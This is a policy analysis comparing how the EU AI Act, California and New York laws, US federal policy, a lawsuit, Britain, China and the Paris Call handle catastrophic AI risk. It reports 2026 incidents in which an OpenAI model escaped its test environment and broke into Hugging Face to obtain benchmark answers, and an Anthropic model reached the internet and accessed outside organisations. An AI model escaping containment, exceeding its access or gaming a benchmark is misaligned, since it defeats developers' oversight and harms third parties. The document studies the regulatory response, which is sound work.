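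Soares reported that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety, and that the Commission has asked for 38 more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Touzet also warned against ignoring biological risks or loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred.

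Even a well-staffed office could only keep a model off the European market. It could not stop an American company from training the model or using it in California. Similarly, a country that banned imports of paint from a chemical plant just across its border would still be exposed to an accident at the plant's storage tank.

### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a benchmark. An Anthropic model also reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relied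 on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The European Commission reports that the act's scientific panel held a special meeting about losses of control on 9 October.

As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Those investigations would have to settle whether the act applied to these tests, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service.

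Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the duty to report serious incidents, because that duty covers only models already on the market. He considers the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. Aviation authorities avoided a similar gap by investigating accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Küsters warns that without a similar arrangement for AI, the public may learn of the next escape only if a developer chooses to disclose it.

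There are good arguments on the other side. The act requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Stanciuc notes that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. That exception probably won't help the Commission much, because its drafters had planned trials in mind and nobody planned for these models to attack other companies.

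Whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model may depend largely on whether the developer has already put it to work. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, argues that a company can put an AI system into service, in the legal sense, by giving it to its own staff. On this reading, the act covers a system that writes code for a developer's European engineers even if no customer ever uses it. Tests that a company runs before such use would still be exempt, though the exemption's exact scope is unclear.

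A separate exemption covers models and systems that a company builds and uses only for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, drawing on EU chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research from product development. Scientific research under that law involves less than a tonne of a substance a year and takes place under controlled conditions. By analogy, a small model that researchers build to study deception might be exempt, while a system that improves a company's next product would not be. Pistillo offers the analogy as a starting point and considers the whole question open. But it suggests that research is sensibly exempted because the researchers have contained the danger, which is no longer true once a model has broken into another company.

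If the act applied only from public release, a developer could avoid it by keeping its most capable model internal. Pistillo points out that the law might then apply to weaker systems but not to the stronger ones inside the company. This matters in practice because, in November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models internal. Under a narrow reading, the act would do little about accidents like those of the summer, and the EU would probably have to amend it.

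### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California came closer than the EU to making developers hold back a dangerous model. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If a violation created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sued before anyone was hurt.

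Even this was not quite the strong version of the precautionary principle. Developers would have had to examine the danger and take reasonable care, but would not have needed a licence, and the state would have had to prove a violation in court.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, which is the weak version of the principle.

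DeepSeek's cheap training run soon supported his point about cost. His point about settings is less convincing. A chatbot is more dangerous in a hospital than in a toy shop, but a model that can escape its developer's control or help someone make a weapon is dangerous wherever people use it.

The legislature then looked for something milder. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's background paper for a hearing that May, said the risks of frontier models were "speculative and remote" for the moment but could be catastrophic or even existential. That September, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure and has been in force since January 2026.

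SB 53 still selects models by size, although that was a reason for the earlier bill's veto. It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and most duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model by the time they release it. The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

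The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The threshold for deaths is lower than the 100 in the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill.

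SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act on internal use. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own use of frontier models, as Pistillo notes. They must also send summaries of these assessments to California's emergency services office.

The state can do little with what it learns. Companies must report a catastrophe within 15 days, or within 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any large developer SB 53 covers, and the law gives nobody the power to shut down a dangerous model. A column in The Progressive is only slightly unfair when it complains about the 15-day limit and says that no government body has the power to do anything about a catastrophe.

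The duty to report incidents also leaves out many near misses, which are among the best evidence anyone is likely to get about a catastrophe that has never happened. If a model escapes but injures nobody, the developer generally has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get round its controls, did so outside a test meant to provoke such deception, and in doing so showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met these conditions.

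New York followed a similar path. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators had agreed to changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

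### Washington and the states

The federal government has moved away from precaution. No federal statute requires developers to test frontier models or obtain licences for them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. On 20 March 2026 his administration published a policy framework asking Congress to "preempt" (override) state AI laws and to speed up the use of AI, according to The Progressive. The administration also advised Congress against creating a new AI regulator.

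The best argument for overriding state laws is that developers could face dozens of conflicting ones. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). But these covered many subjects, including deepfakes and biased hiring software. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are only two of them, and they are so alike that a developer could comply with both at little extra cost. The argument is stronger for replacing state laws with one national rule than for overriding them without a replacement. If Congress overrode the two acts without replacing them, American developers would have no legal duties written specifically for catastrophic risk.

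The framework does not change the law by itself, and Congress has resisted the idea before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. According to Soares, a year later, after the break-in at Hugging Face, some members of Congress proposed that developers include a mechanism to suspend or shut down their models when severe risks arise.

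### Asking a court to stop development

Rather than wait for legislators, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026).

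The plaintiffs need no new statute, because California law already lets a judge prohibit an "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The legislature left the word "unfair" broad so that courts could deal with practices it had not foreseen. Under one common test, the judge weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. A court that applied this test to frontier AI would compare the harm of banning a safe practice with the harm of allowing a dangerous one, much as a regulator would. The plaintiffs also cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, and the companies will find it awkward to dismiss those warnings as speculation.

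Plaintiffs would face considerable obstacles. They bear the burden of proof, and a warning that harm might happen does not prove that it will. Private plaintiffs must also show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the harm they fear lies in the future. Judges may decline a case that would require them to set complex economic policy. The companies could also argue that the legislature considered these dangers in SB 53 and chose to require disclosure rather than impose a ban. That argument is not decisive, because a legislature can regulate an activity without declaring it fair.

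A halt therefore seems unlikely, and it would not bind developers outside the case, such as those in China. If the suit gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents, it could still reveal embarrassing facts, as a lawsuit did after Three Mile Island.

### Britain, China and the Paris Call

Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles on AI should come before a domestic bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). He wants a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and independent checks, which Britain would promote during its G20 presidency in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026).

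Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for more in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026): a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee was concerned mainly with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, so its bill would not necessarily do much about catastrophes. But the committee did object that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems.

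An international agreement would deal with the fear of falling behind less careful rivals, which no domestic law can do alone, but negotiating one may take years. Until Parliament acts, the UK's AI Security Institute can test a frontier model if the developer cooperates, but it can't block a release.

Since 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. This form of prior approval is closer to the strong version than anything in Europe or the United States, although officials look mainly for political and other forbidden content. The rules also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they leave much the same gap as a narrow reading of the AI Act. China's economic planning agency has promised faster AI legislation and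 safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). If those standards apply to training, they could close that gap.

That same month six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. But they set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026).

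### The regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers it | When it applies | Who must prove what | Can anyone stop the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notice during development, other duties by release; disputed for earlier testing | The developer assesses its own risks; the Commission must justify intervening | The Commission can press for withdrawal from the EU market, but can't stop training abroad |
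| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Before training and before release | The developer takes reasonable care; the state proves a violation | A court could have, if public safety was in imminent danger |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | At release, during internal use and after incidents | The developer describes its precautions; the state proves a violation | No, only fines |
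| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53, with faster incident reports | Much as in SB 53 | No, only fines |
| US federal law | No rule specific to frontier models | – | – | No specific power |
| Britain | The developer's consent to testing | Usually before release | Nobody has to prove anything | No |
| China | A public service that could influence opinion | Before public release | The company must pass an assessment, mainly of content | Yes, officials can refuse a public launch |
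| Public Citizen's lawsuit | A complaint about an unfair practice | Before the feared harm | The plaintiffs prove that the practice is unfair | A court could stop the companies it names |
| Paris Call | A voluntary signature | "Where appropriate" | Nobody has to prove anything | No |

The Western rules in force are versions of the weak principle. If the evidence about a frontier model is inconclusive, the developer may release the model unless the developer has promised otherwise in its own safety framework. Under the rules, developers can no longer offer the excuse that nobody looked for the danger, and they must produce evidence that a government could use later. Only the EU's rules give an official the power to press for a model's withdrawal, and the EU has not yet used that power in public.

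### What the experts advise

Experts disagree about whether governments should go further. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) of RAND, an American research institute, asked 24 US-based specialists in AI technology and policy about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The specialists showed little enthusiasm for most of them. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising. They thought mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop or use AI were the least promising.

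The study used the Delphi method, in which the same people answer in several rounds and can reconsider after seeing the group's responses. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, participants judged how desirable and how feasible each measure was as a way to make developers reduce the chance of a catastrophe. They became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on.

These ratings are opinions about measures that mostly did not exist yet, so they don't show that strict rules fail to prevent accidents. A specialist might also give mandatory audits a low rating because they think Congress will never require them, even if they think the audits would work well. The survey ended seven months before Newsom signed SB 53 and well over a year before the escapes of 2026, which might have changed some minds.

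The study's political forecast has been fairly accurate so far. The participants thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, and Romanosky and colleagues suggested that progress might depend on the states and on voluntary efforts. California and New York both passed their laws later in 2025. The two favoured measures are also worth having. Legal protection for outside researchers has few drawbacks and could reveal some of the near misses that SB 53 leaves out. Voluntary standards are a weaker safeguard, because the developer most likely to ignore them is the one that most underestimates the danger.

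On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group called for stronger safeguards in a joint statement, published as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough and that safety and security should be "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI. Lower-risk applications could move faster, but the advisers want tougher tests, human supervision and working safeguards wherever a deployment is risky, largely autonomous or hard to undo. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems without depending on the companies that make them.

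RAND's specialists and the European advisers could both be right, because the specialists were partly judging what the United States would accept, while the advisers were saying what a government should demand. The advisers' emphasis on reversibility also fits the theory of option value.

The triggers in the table depend on computing power, cost, revenue or audience size rather than reversibility, which is harder to measure. The same rules can therefore apply to a model that its developer can switch off and to one whose weights are already public. The Commission's power to have a model recalled is useful while the model is on the developer's own servers, but nearly useless once the weights are published. To prevent harm from published weights, a regulator would have to act before release, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires the developer to wait for approval.
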